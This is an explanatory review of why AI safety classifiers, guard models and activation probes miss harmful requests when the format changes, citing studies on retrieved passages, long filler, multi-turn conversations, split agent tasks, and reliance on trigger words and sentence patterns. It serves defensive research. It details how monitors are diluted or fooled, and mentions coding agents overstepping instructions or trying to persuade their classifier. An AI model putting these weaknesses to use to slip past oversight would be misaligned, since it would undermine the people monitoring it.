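# Why safety classifiers fail when the task format around a request changes

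## What safety classifiers check and what a change of format is

A safety classifier is a program that labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train those models to refuse harmful requests. The models sometimes comply anyway, so the companies add classifiers as a second check. A "safe" label lets the text through, while an "unsafe" label can stop a reply, send the case to a human or lead to action against a user's account.

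People can make the same harmful request in a single line, in the middle of a pasted document, over ten turns of conversation, or by giving the task to a software agent. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) observe in *UNIGUARD* that a classifier trained on one of these forms frequently fails on the others, even when the harm is identical.

### Where a classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, usually together with the request, because a reply such as "yes, but only after midnight" means little without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that judge each response in the context of the full conversation, which addresses weaknesses in earlier systems that examined outputs in isolation.

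A classifier in the third position reads the log of an agent, a language model that uses tools to run commands, open files and send messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier for the company's coding agent. It checks risky actions before they run, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test where paid human testers caught 143.

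### Three kinds of classifier

A guard model is usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on examples with safety labels. Widely used guards include Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which write their verdicts as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) consider this wasteful for classification. They built a guard that scores all its labels in one pass and is nearly as accurate as guards 23 to 90 times its size. Some guards use more labels than "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3Guard also has "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

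An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the sums over the text. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the model they monitor.

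The third option is a general model instructed in writing to act as judge, with no special training for the job. Anthropic's agent classifier is one example, and it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kramár and colleagues point out that a judge about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of a service.

Companies therefore combine the kinds of classifier in a cascade. Google DeepMind's version uses two cut-offs on the probe's score. The system passes text below the lower cut-off, flags text above the upper one, and has a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash decide anything in between. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Flash and got a lower error than Flash achieves alone, at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI screens for biological misuse with a fast topic classifier backed by a reasoning model. In any cascade, the stronger classifier never receives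 what the first one lets through, so if an unfamiliar format leads the first to pass a harmful request, the second cannot catch it.

### From text to verdict

Take a mild case: someone wants to read a flatmate's text messages without the flatmate noticing. The system first places the request in the guard model's template, next to the safety policy, and splits the whole into tokens. The guard then computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible label. Suppose "unsafe" gets 1.2 and "safe" gets −0.3. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability:

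$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

For guards that write their verdict, *TWGuard* (2026) reads this probability off the first token, which is either "safe" or "unsafe".

The system flags a request if its score reaches a set threshold, so the same request may be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 and pass at 0.9. Operators usually choose the threshold by its effect on harmless traffic, because most of their traffic is harmless. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) sets each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts and then keeps it fixed. Even that strict setting would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests a day. Adjusting a threshold is also useful only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that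 a guard that reasons before its verdict gives 99.8% of its scores as zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust its threshold.

The last step is to act on the classifier's result. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists adding instructions that steer the model's reply, stopping the reply entirely in a narrow set of cases, and taking measures against the account. When an action is blocked, the coding agent receives the reason so that it can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the human.

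The score depends on every token in the input, including tokens unrelated to the harm, so the format of a request affects the verdict.

### One case in five formats

Task format is every aspect of a request's presentation that does not change the potential harm, including the kind of task, the surrounding text, the turn structure and the layout of a log. The flatmate case can be presented in at least five formats.

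1. As a direct question, it is one sentence asking how to read the messages unnoticed.
2. Inside a summarization task, it is the fourth of six pasted notes. The user wants a one-line summary of each note and an answer to any question the notes contain.
3. In a conversation, the user begins with phone backups, moves on to shared computers, mentions the flatmate in the third turn and reaches the request in the fifth.
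4. With retrieved documents, a search system attaches five encyclopedia passages about text messaging to the direct question. The term for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
5. In a tool log, the user gives the job to an agent, and the log shows the agent finding a phone backup on a shared computer and copying the messages out.

The harm in all five is covert access to someone's private messages, but differences in detail can still change the verdict. If the agent had declined, the log would be a different case, not just a different format, because under the judging instructions in *RePolicy* (2026), an agent's behavior is safe when it refuses a harmful request. A summary with no answer attached could also deserve a different verdict.

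Pham and colleagues give a more systematic account. They call each concrete input a "view" of an underlying safety case and name six dimensions along which views differ.

| Dimension | Examples | In the flatmate case |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | User request, assistant response, whole dialogue, agent behavior | The question, or what the agent did |
| Interaction structure | Single turn, several turns, tool use, several agents | One turn or five |
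| Agency | User, assistant, single agent, planner with executors | The user asks, or an agent acts |
| Context span | Prompt only, response only, nearby dialogue, full log | The question with or without the passages |
| Policy | Fixed list of harms, task-specific policy, user-defined policy | A general privacy rule, or a household's own rule |
| Serialization | Plain text, chat transcript, JSON tool log | A sentence, or a structured record |

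Serialization varies considerably in practice. To run different guards on the same agent logs, *RePolicy* had to give ShieldGemma a role-labelled transcript with a yes-or-no question, and give AgentDoG 1.5 separate blocks for user, agent and environment plus a profile of the available tools. Policy is the awkward dimension, because a new policy can change which verdict is correct. Pham and colleagues also distinguish new content, such as an unfamiliar type of fraud in a familiar chat layout, from new formats.

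### What format invariance requires

Write $f(s,a)$ for the classifier's verdict on case $s$ in format $a$. The classifier is format-invariant if

$$f(s,a) = f(s,b)$$

for every case $s$ and every pair of formats $a$ and $b$ that leave its harm unchanged. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, state a concrete instance: an input classifier should give a query the same label with and without retrieved documents. They measure departures by the flip rate, the share of cases whose label changes.

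A classifier that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero, so invariance is useful only if the classifier is also accurate. For this reason, She and colleagues also separate flips that break a correct verdict from flips that fix a wrong one. Invariance here applies only to verdicts, so a harmful case whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.55 when the format changes still counts as stable at a threshold of 0.5.

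### Training on some formats, working on others

Machine learning has a general name for this problem, domain generalization, which *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) traces to work from 2011 on sorting cells in laboratory data. The data come from several environments, each with its own distribution of texts and labels. Chat prompts from one dataset could be one environment and agent logs from another could be a second. Let $R^e(f)$ be the risk of classifier $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average loss, a penalty for wrong or badly uncertain predictions. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the aim as

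$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The goal is to find the classifier that performs best in its worst environment. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment the classifier may meet, but the developer has data from only a few. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that success on arbitrary new environments is impossible, so a method must assume something about how environments are related. For formats, the natural assumption is that a request's harm stays the same when its presentation changes.

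Ordinary training has a different aim. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools all $n$ training examples and minimizes their average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This formula treats a clue that holds only in the pool the same as one that holds everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network can lower its training error by using the landscape to identify the animal, and then misclassify a cow at the beach.

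The same arithmetic applies to formats. For example, a pool of 1,000 training texts might contain 600 bare questions, of which 400 are harmful, and 400 long documents, of which only 40 are harmful. A rule that flags every question and passes every document gets 760 right without using the content. A trained classifier will use the content too, but using the format as well still makes it more accurate on this pool. If a text's wording is three times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones in either format, its odds of being harmful as a bare question are 3 × 400/200, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. As a document, its odds are 3 × 40/360, or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the question and passes the document. Both probabilities are correct for the training pool, which is why ERM favors them. But if the classifier is later used on documents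 of which half are harmful, the correct probability for the document is 75%.

This requires the classifier to detect the format, which seems to be easy. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained simple probes on a model's activations to tell three reasoning benchmarks apart, and got 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once they removed the influence of source, number of answer options and response length. The experiment had nothing to do with safety, so it shows only that information about format is available in the activations.

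ERM does not have to use the clue, either. If the same share of questions and documents in the pool had been harmful, format would have carried no information about the label in this example. Plain training on pooled data has been a strong baseline across domain generalization research, which *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* calls a persistent puzzle.

### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a classifier gives these verdicts on 1,000 texts.

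| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80%. The remaining 20% is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 18 of 900 or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 98 or about 82%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

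$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 18 + 20} \approx 0.81$$

F1 depends on how many of the test texts are harmful. If 900 were harmful instead of 100, with the same recall and false-positive rate, F1 would rise to 0.88. A difference in F1 between a chat benchmark and an agent benchmark therefore does not by itself measure the effect of the format.

Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging raises recall but also produces more false positives. The first stage of Anthropic's agent classifier blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A second, slower stage reviews the actions the first has flagged and reduces that rate to 0.4%. The full system, however, misses 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions.

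AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A classifier with a high AUC can still miss many harmful requests at the threshold in use. WildGuard flagged 99% of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly. When Karne reworded them to be indirect, it flagged only 54%, although its AUC against harmless prompts was still 0.96.

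Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy. The usual version sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If a bin holds 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and 80 are right, its gap is 15 percentage points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest at classification but less reliable in their confidence. Unreliable confidence matters when a system automatically blocks or passes the confident cases and defers the rest for review. Some authors also call a threshold "calibrated" when it produces the intended error rates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls those error rates the operating point and distinguishes them from calibration error.

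### Ordinary changes and deliberate attacks

A format can change without anyone trying to evade the classifier. She and colleagues attached ordinary Wikipedia passages to their queries, and they distinguish this setting from one in which an attacker plants text in the document collection. An attacker looks for whatever form the classifier misses, and looks again after every repair. Agent logs and long documents come from how people use the system, regardless of what the classifier does. A fair sample of this month's tool logs is therefore some guide to next month's, while success against known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) is a much weaker guide to success against the next one.

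Progress on one problem may not carry over to the other. Kramár and colleagues report errors on long inputs and conversations separately from errors on jailbreaks and automated attacks. Their new probe designs handled long inputs better but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. The two problems overlap mainly because attackers can exploit a format that a classifier handles badly by accident.

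## How much detection is lost with added documents, conversations and agent logs

The simplest way to measure the effect of format is to add harmless text around a harmful request without rewording it, so that any change in the classifier's verdict comes from the added text. Researchers have done this with retrieved documents and very long prompts. Conversations and agent tasks are harder to test, because spreading a request over several turns or steps also changes its wording and sometimes how much of the harm is visible.

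### Retrieved documents

She and her colleagues took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, they used a keyword search to pick five passages from English Wikipedia and a standard template to join them to the query. Five classifiers then judged every query with and without its passages. The classifiers were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which worked from the same written instructions.

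Adding the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five classifiers. Every query was harmful, so the 72% of flips that went to "safe" were new misses. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with about 24% of its verdicts flipped, nine in ten of them to "safe". For every 100 harmful queries, the passages caused it to make about 22 new misses and 2 new catches.

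Adding the passages also changed the classifiers' verdicts on responses. Eight language models produced 54,179 responses to the queries, and each classifier judged every response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. The passages flipped 8.4% of verdicts. The responses had no safety labels, so She and colleagues checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable classifier on queries and the least stable on responses, so a classifier's stability on one is a poor guide to its stability on the other.

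Most of the flips appear with the first passage. When GPT-oss-20B judged responses, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. On queries, three of the five classifiers hardly changed between one passage and ten. The paper concludes that length is unlikely to be the main cause. Relevance does not explain much either, since random passages produced fewer flips on queries than relevant ones for three classifiers and more for the other two. All these conditions attach material to a bare question. The template that comes with the first passage also adds an instruction to answer from the documents and the model's own knowledge. Without a test of the template alone, it is unclear how many flips come from the passages and how many from the instruction.

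The number of passages does affect the direction of the flips. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips were from right to wrong, so new misses and new catches nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, the share was 95%. Llama Guard 3's share rose from 50% to 75%. The miss rate can therefore keep rising even when the flip rate levels off.

The added passages also shifted verdicts on harmless queries toward "safe". She et al. tested 1,569 queries from sets of innocent questions that classifiers tend to flag. About 14% of verdicts flipped, and a third of these flips were new errors, while most corrected a false alarm. The passages thus made the classifiers more lenient in general, which reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful queries through. The classifiers may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or they may fall back on "safe" when an input becomes complicated, and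 the results fit both explanations.

Two simple remedies helped little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason at length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on responses. At the same setting, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the five classifiers in the prompt to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips for three of them on queries and for all five on responses. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on queries were from right to wrong.

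### Long inputs

Ten Wikipedia passages are much shorter than a code repository or a book. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed about 15,200 labelled texts from 17 test sets inside neutral Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 guards, counting Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes separately. From the shortest inputs to the longest, recall fell by 50 points on average, while the share of harmless texts labelled safe fell by only 1.3 points.

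The guards differed greatly in how soon they failed. Llama Guard 4's recall dropped from 56% at 256 words to 25% at about 1,000. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode still flagged 80% at 4,000 words, then fell to 33% at the full length. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, OpenAI's guard version of GPT-oss, went from 84% to 69% over the whole range. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero, partly because 40% of its outputs at the longest setting were not readable verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors. The type of filler made some difference. In a smaller test with six guards, recall fell by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

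Lengthening an input also shrinks the harmful part's share of it. To separate the effects of length and dilution, Chen and colleagues filled some inputs with copies of the harmful text instead of neutral text. Recall fell from 85% to 67.5% with the copies, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with neutral filler. Length alone therefore lowered recall by about 18 points, and dilution accounts for most of the rest of the drop. The effect of length may be somewhat larger, because repeating the harmful text gives a guard more chances to detect it.

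Dilution is visible in the guards' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes at a given position. In six guards, the share of attention from the verdict position to the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. Removing all the filler raised average recall from 48% to 70%. When Chen and colleagues instead removed the harmful text and kept an equal amount of random filler, the guards flagged only 24%, so shortening an input helps only if the harmful text is kept.

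For a probe that averages its scores over all tokens, dilution is plain arithmetic. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. Alone, the request averages 4. With 500 tokens of code attached, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 + 500 \times (-1)}{550} \approx -0.55$$

and a probe with its cut-off at zero passes it.

Kramár and colleagues measured the loss of detection on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table also includes two Gemini models prompted to act as judges.

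| Classifier | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False positives, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
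| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The short and long tests used different requests, which could explain gaps of a few points but not a rise from 10% to 88%.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The window probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In simplified form, with $v_j$ the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight, the result is

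$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer lower this number. Using the highest single-token score has the same advantage, but gives a long prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the cut-off, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged. Averaging over ten tokens smooths out isolated spikes, which probably explains much of the difference between 82.1% and 1.2%. Training on long prompts worked about as well as the window design, but made training 22 times as expensive.

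Some failures on long inputs happen because the guard cuts off part of the text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined a guard that compares each prompt with its nearest labelled examples. One of its components cut off every text after 256 tokens, so it never received harm that came later. On long prompts, the part of the guard that uses a language model's activations had an AUC of 0.554, barely better than guessing. Using separate example banks for short and long texts and taking readings at several points in the prompt raised this to 0.828 without retraining.

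A similar fix works for ordinary guards. Chen and colleagues split each input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each chunk and flagged the whole input if the guard classified any chunk as unsafe. Adjusting the chunk size to the input's length raised the average F1 of six guards from 65% to 82% on the researchers' own test set, though the extra passes require more computation. The method depends on the harmful content fitting inside one chunk.

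### Conversations

In a conversation, the harm may be spread across several messages. Kramár and colleagues tested synthetic conversations that begin harmlessly and turn into requests for help with an attack. Their window probe missed 26% of these conversations, compared with 8.6% of short attacks, even though its training data included conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the conversations and also 8.6% of the short attacks.

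*LLaVAShield* (2025) found much lower detection in conversations that combine text and images. Qwen3Guard flagged 15.5% of 129 unsafe dialogues, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 25.6%. Together with a third, image-only guard, they flagged 38.8%, counting every dialogue that at least one of the three flagged. But Qwen3Guard reads only text, and the test treated Llama Guard 4 as a single-turn guard, so these figures partly reflect information that the guards never received. A guard trained on such dialogues flagged 89.9%.

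In another comparison, most guards did better on conversations. For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used published safety policies to generate more than 100,000 safe and unsafe examples, written as statements, as questions or instructions, and as conversations. They compared the formats on computer code and cybersecurity, leaving out five guards whose F1 was below 0.1. F1 was higher on conversations for 12 of the remaining 14 guards in code and 13 in cybersecurity, with an average gain of more than 5%. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra context, including the model's replies, which can make a vague request easier to recognize as harmful.

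These results are compatible because a conversation can either add evidence, as when a model's reply spells out what the user was hinting at, or spread the same evidence over many turns. The effect on detection depends on which is more common in the test set, so no single figure for detection loss applies to all multi-turn conversations.

A detector can also look ready for conversations because the harmless examples in its test were too easy. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) studies detectors that use a gradient, a list of numbers describing how to change a model's parameters to make a given output more likely. The detector compares a prompt's gradient with a stored direction typical of unsafe prompts. It reached an AUC of 0.98 at telling human-written attacks from synthetic harmless conversations. When the harmless conversations were realistic, it separated the two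 groups best by scoring a single turn without the earlier ones.

### Agent tasks and logs

Agent tasks can spread harm even more thinly. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks for agents that operate a computer, each of which breaks a harmful goal into steps that look acceptable on their own. The researchers gave four guards the first step, then the first two, and so on up to the complete task.

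| Guard | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The low rates in the first column may be correct, because a step can be harmless by itself. The last column is the real test, and the best guard missed 73% of the tasks there. Feng and colleagues also report higher rates at four steps, up to 35%, but only for the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, so these figures do not show that detection falls when a guard sees the rest of the task.

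The guards read descriptions of the steps, not logs of what an agent did. Real logs would add commands and their results, which might make the harm easier to detect or hide it among routine output. The table also doesn't show how often each guard flags harmless tasks, so Llama Guard 3 may be better at recognizing these harms, or it may flag more of everything.

The three Qwen3Guard models score within 1.3 points of one another on complete tasks, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that performance is limited by the training data rather than model size. If the training examples contain few harms spread over several steps, a larger model has no more opportunity to learn about them than a smaller one. But the scores would also be similar if the descriptions contained too little evidence for any guard to do better. Testing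 human readers on the same descriptions would help distinguish between these explanations.

Other evidence about model size is weaker than it looks. Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version, with an average F1 of 0.485 against 0.423. But the smaller guard's recall is between 44% and 53% in every domain, with an F1 close to 0.5, which is about what a coin toss would give on a test set that is half harmful.

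A guard's recall on logs of actual tool use can depend heavily on the test set. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe tool actions in logs based on the AgentHarm benchmark, 15% in logs based on Agent Security Bench and 22% in logs based on AgentDojo. AgentHarm consists of openly harmful user requests, while the other two concentrate on attacks against the agent, such as instructions planted in material it reads. A likely reason for the gap is that Llama Guard was trained on harmful content, which is much closer to openly harmful requests than to attacks on an agent. *ToolSafe*'s own guard, which was trained to judge tool actions, caught 97%, 94% and 89% respectively, so the logs contained enough evidence to detect most of the unsafe actions.

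Training on agent logs does not make a guard reliable on every part of a log. *StepGuard* (2026) finds that AgentDoG, a guard for agents, had a higher average F1 than the general model it was built on for complete logs, but a lower one for single steps. A model's written reasoning often appears between an agent's actions, and *TRACE* (2026) finds that 18 guards classified reasoning much less accurately than prompts or final answers.

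### Kinds of task

A request can also change format without becoming longer or more spread out, for example when a question becomes a multiple-choice item. Early work on this tested chat models rather than the classifiers that screen them. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on three tasks using 1,442 harmful queries. In the open task, the model responded to the query. In the multiple-choice task, it chose the better of a harmful answer and a refusal. In the judgment task, it labelled a given answer as safe or unsafe.

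The models' safety failure rates ranged from 0% to 2.7% in the open task, 4% to 66% in multiple choice and 8% to 50% in judgment. GPT-4 failed on none of the open questions, 6% of the multiple-choice questions and 15% of the judgment questions. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 2%, 66% and 43%. Training a model to refuse a harmful request had therefore not taught it to recognize harm reliably in a different task.

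The three rates count failures differently, however. In the open task, a failure is a harmful answer, while in the other two it is any wrong or unusable reply. Llama 2 13B failed 32% of the multiple-choice items, but in nearly half of those failures it did not pick an answer, often because it refused.

The judgment task resembles what a prompted judge does, so these results are relevant to that kind of classifier. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut Llama 3 8B's error rate on judgments from 43% to 16%, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the task caused many of its errors. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised Claude 3 Haiku's multiple-choice error rate from 4% to 14%. These are old models, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more important finding here is that the same harmful queries can produce very different results depending on what the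 model has to do with them.

### What each comparison holds constant

These comparisons differ in what else changes along with the format.

| Comparison | Harmful content | Length | Visible evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and colleagues: query with and without passages | Identical | Grows | Unchanged |
| Chen and colleagues: short and long filler | Different texts from the same test sets | Grows | Smaller share of the input |
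| Kramár and colleagues: short and long attacks | Different requests on one topic | Grows | Smaller share of the input |
| Kang and colleagues: single messages and conversations | Rewritten | Grows | Often more |
| Feng and colleagues: one step and all steps | Parts of the same task | Grows | More |
| Mou and colleagues: open questions and other tasks | Same queries | Grows | Candidate answers added |

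The input gets longer in every row, but only Chen and colleagues measured the effect of length separately, by repeating the harmful text. Their result of about 18 points applies to inputs of 32,768 words. It is weak evidence about the effect of adding a few retrieved passages, where She and colleagues found that most flips came with the first passage.

Topic stays roughly constant within each row but differs between benchmarks, and a change of topic can affect a guard's score more than any change of format. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flagged 70% of harmful cybersecurity examples but only 7.5% of harmful code-generation examples. Both sets contain statements, instructions and conversations, so format is unlikely to explain the gap.

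The evidence visible to the classifier is the hardest factor to control because it often changes with the format. Removing steps from an agent task hides part of the harm, and a model's reply in a conversation can reveal information missing from the request. The losses for retrieved passages and neutral filler are therefore the best estimates of the effect of format alone. Detection fell by 7 points on average with five passages and by about 50 points with filler of up to 32,768 words. A comparable estimate for conversations and agent logs would require the same case in both formats, with the same facts available to the classifier.

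## Learning sentence patterns and trigger words in place of harm

A classifier may miss harm in a new format because it learned to detect the wording of harmful prompts in the old formats instead of the harm itself. Harmful prompts in a training set tend to share vocabulary and phrasing, and ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested activation probes for this fault and identified two spurious features. One is the sentence pattern, such as the usual phrasing of a request for instructions. The other is the trigger word, such as "bomb", which is common in harmful prompts and rare in harmless ones. Sentence pattern is part of the format, so a probe that relies on it can miss the same request phrased another way. A probe that relies on trigger words also raises false alarms on harmless text that contains them.

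### The same fault in toxicity filters

Filters for online comments had this problem years earlier. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) uses Civil Comments, a dataset of about 2 million comments from news sites. Annotators labelled about 28% of the comments concerning black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. The odds of a toxic label are therefore roughly three times as high when a comment mentions that identity, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity, even in a friendly comment. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier backed by Google, had this problem in real use.

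Dialect caused a related problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The labels were partly at fault, because annotators had misjudged the dialect. On a test set labelled by the same annotators, a classifier would score higher for repeating their mistake.

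### Probes on unfamiliar data

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of three chat models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their main probe was a support vector machine, which draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The harmful prompts came from one public benchmark and the harmless ones from other datasets, such as the everyday instructions in Alpaca. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful prompts not used in training, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

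Every prompt in those two sets is harmful, so accuracy here is the same as recall. The probes labelled at least 57% of these new prompts harmless, so they were not guessing. Sentence pattern could explain this result. Alpaca contains commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". If the harmful training prompts are mostly questions, a probe can learn to flag questions and pass commands, including harmful ones.

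### Three tests of what the probes learned

In the first test, Wang and colleagues trained n-gram classifiers, which count single words and short runs of words, without using the language model. These classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, so a probe's high score on such data is not evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. The test does not establish that the probes use the same words as the n-gram classifiers, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

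In the second test, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the dangerous words with harmless ones while preserving the grammar, the sentence structure and the number of words in each phrase. In the flatmate case, "How can I read my flatmate's messages without them noticing?" might become "How can I read my flatmate's magazines without them noticing?" The probes on the smallest model correctly classified only about 23% to 30% of these cleaned sentences as harmless and flagged the rest as harmful.

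If the probes had relied on the dangerous words alone, removing those words should have stopped most of the alarms, so the result suggests that they also rely on what was left, mainly the sentence pattern. However, the cleaned sentences were sometimes strange. Replacements were supposed to resemble the original words in sound or form, and one of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Phrases like "without them noticing" can also survive the cleaning, so leftover signs of harm or odd English may have caused some of the alarms.

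In the third test, Wang and colleagues had the cleaned sentences rephrased and restructured in a way meant to preserve their harmless meaning. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, and the change in phrasing probably explains the improvement.

However, this test used only harmless sentences. A probe that calls every unfamiliar sentence harmless would also score 100%, and the results on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that these probes tend to do so. The third test shows that the probes depend on phrasing, but not how much harm they would miss when the phrasing changes. Measuring that would require rewording the original harmful sentences and checking whether the probes still flag them. Karne's indirect rewordings, many of which WildGuard missed, are a similar test, but they were used on a guard model and changed the tone more.

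### Alarming words in harmless questions

To test for trigger words, Wang and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes XSTest as having 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, so "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts.

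That rate is far too high for practical use, but trigger words may not account for all of it. Many XSTest prompts are questions, so a probe that associates questions with harm would flag some of them whatever words they contained. Testing the probe on equally short questions without alarming words would show how much the words add to the rate.

*The Illusion of Intent* tests the role of trigger words by deleting the most predictive ones. The probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, so they ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones more than 90% of the time. The probes clearly depended on the deleted words, but the activations still separated the two classes, since reversing the probes' scores would give an AUC above 0.90. Deleting words may itself have introduced a new difference between the classes.

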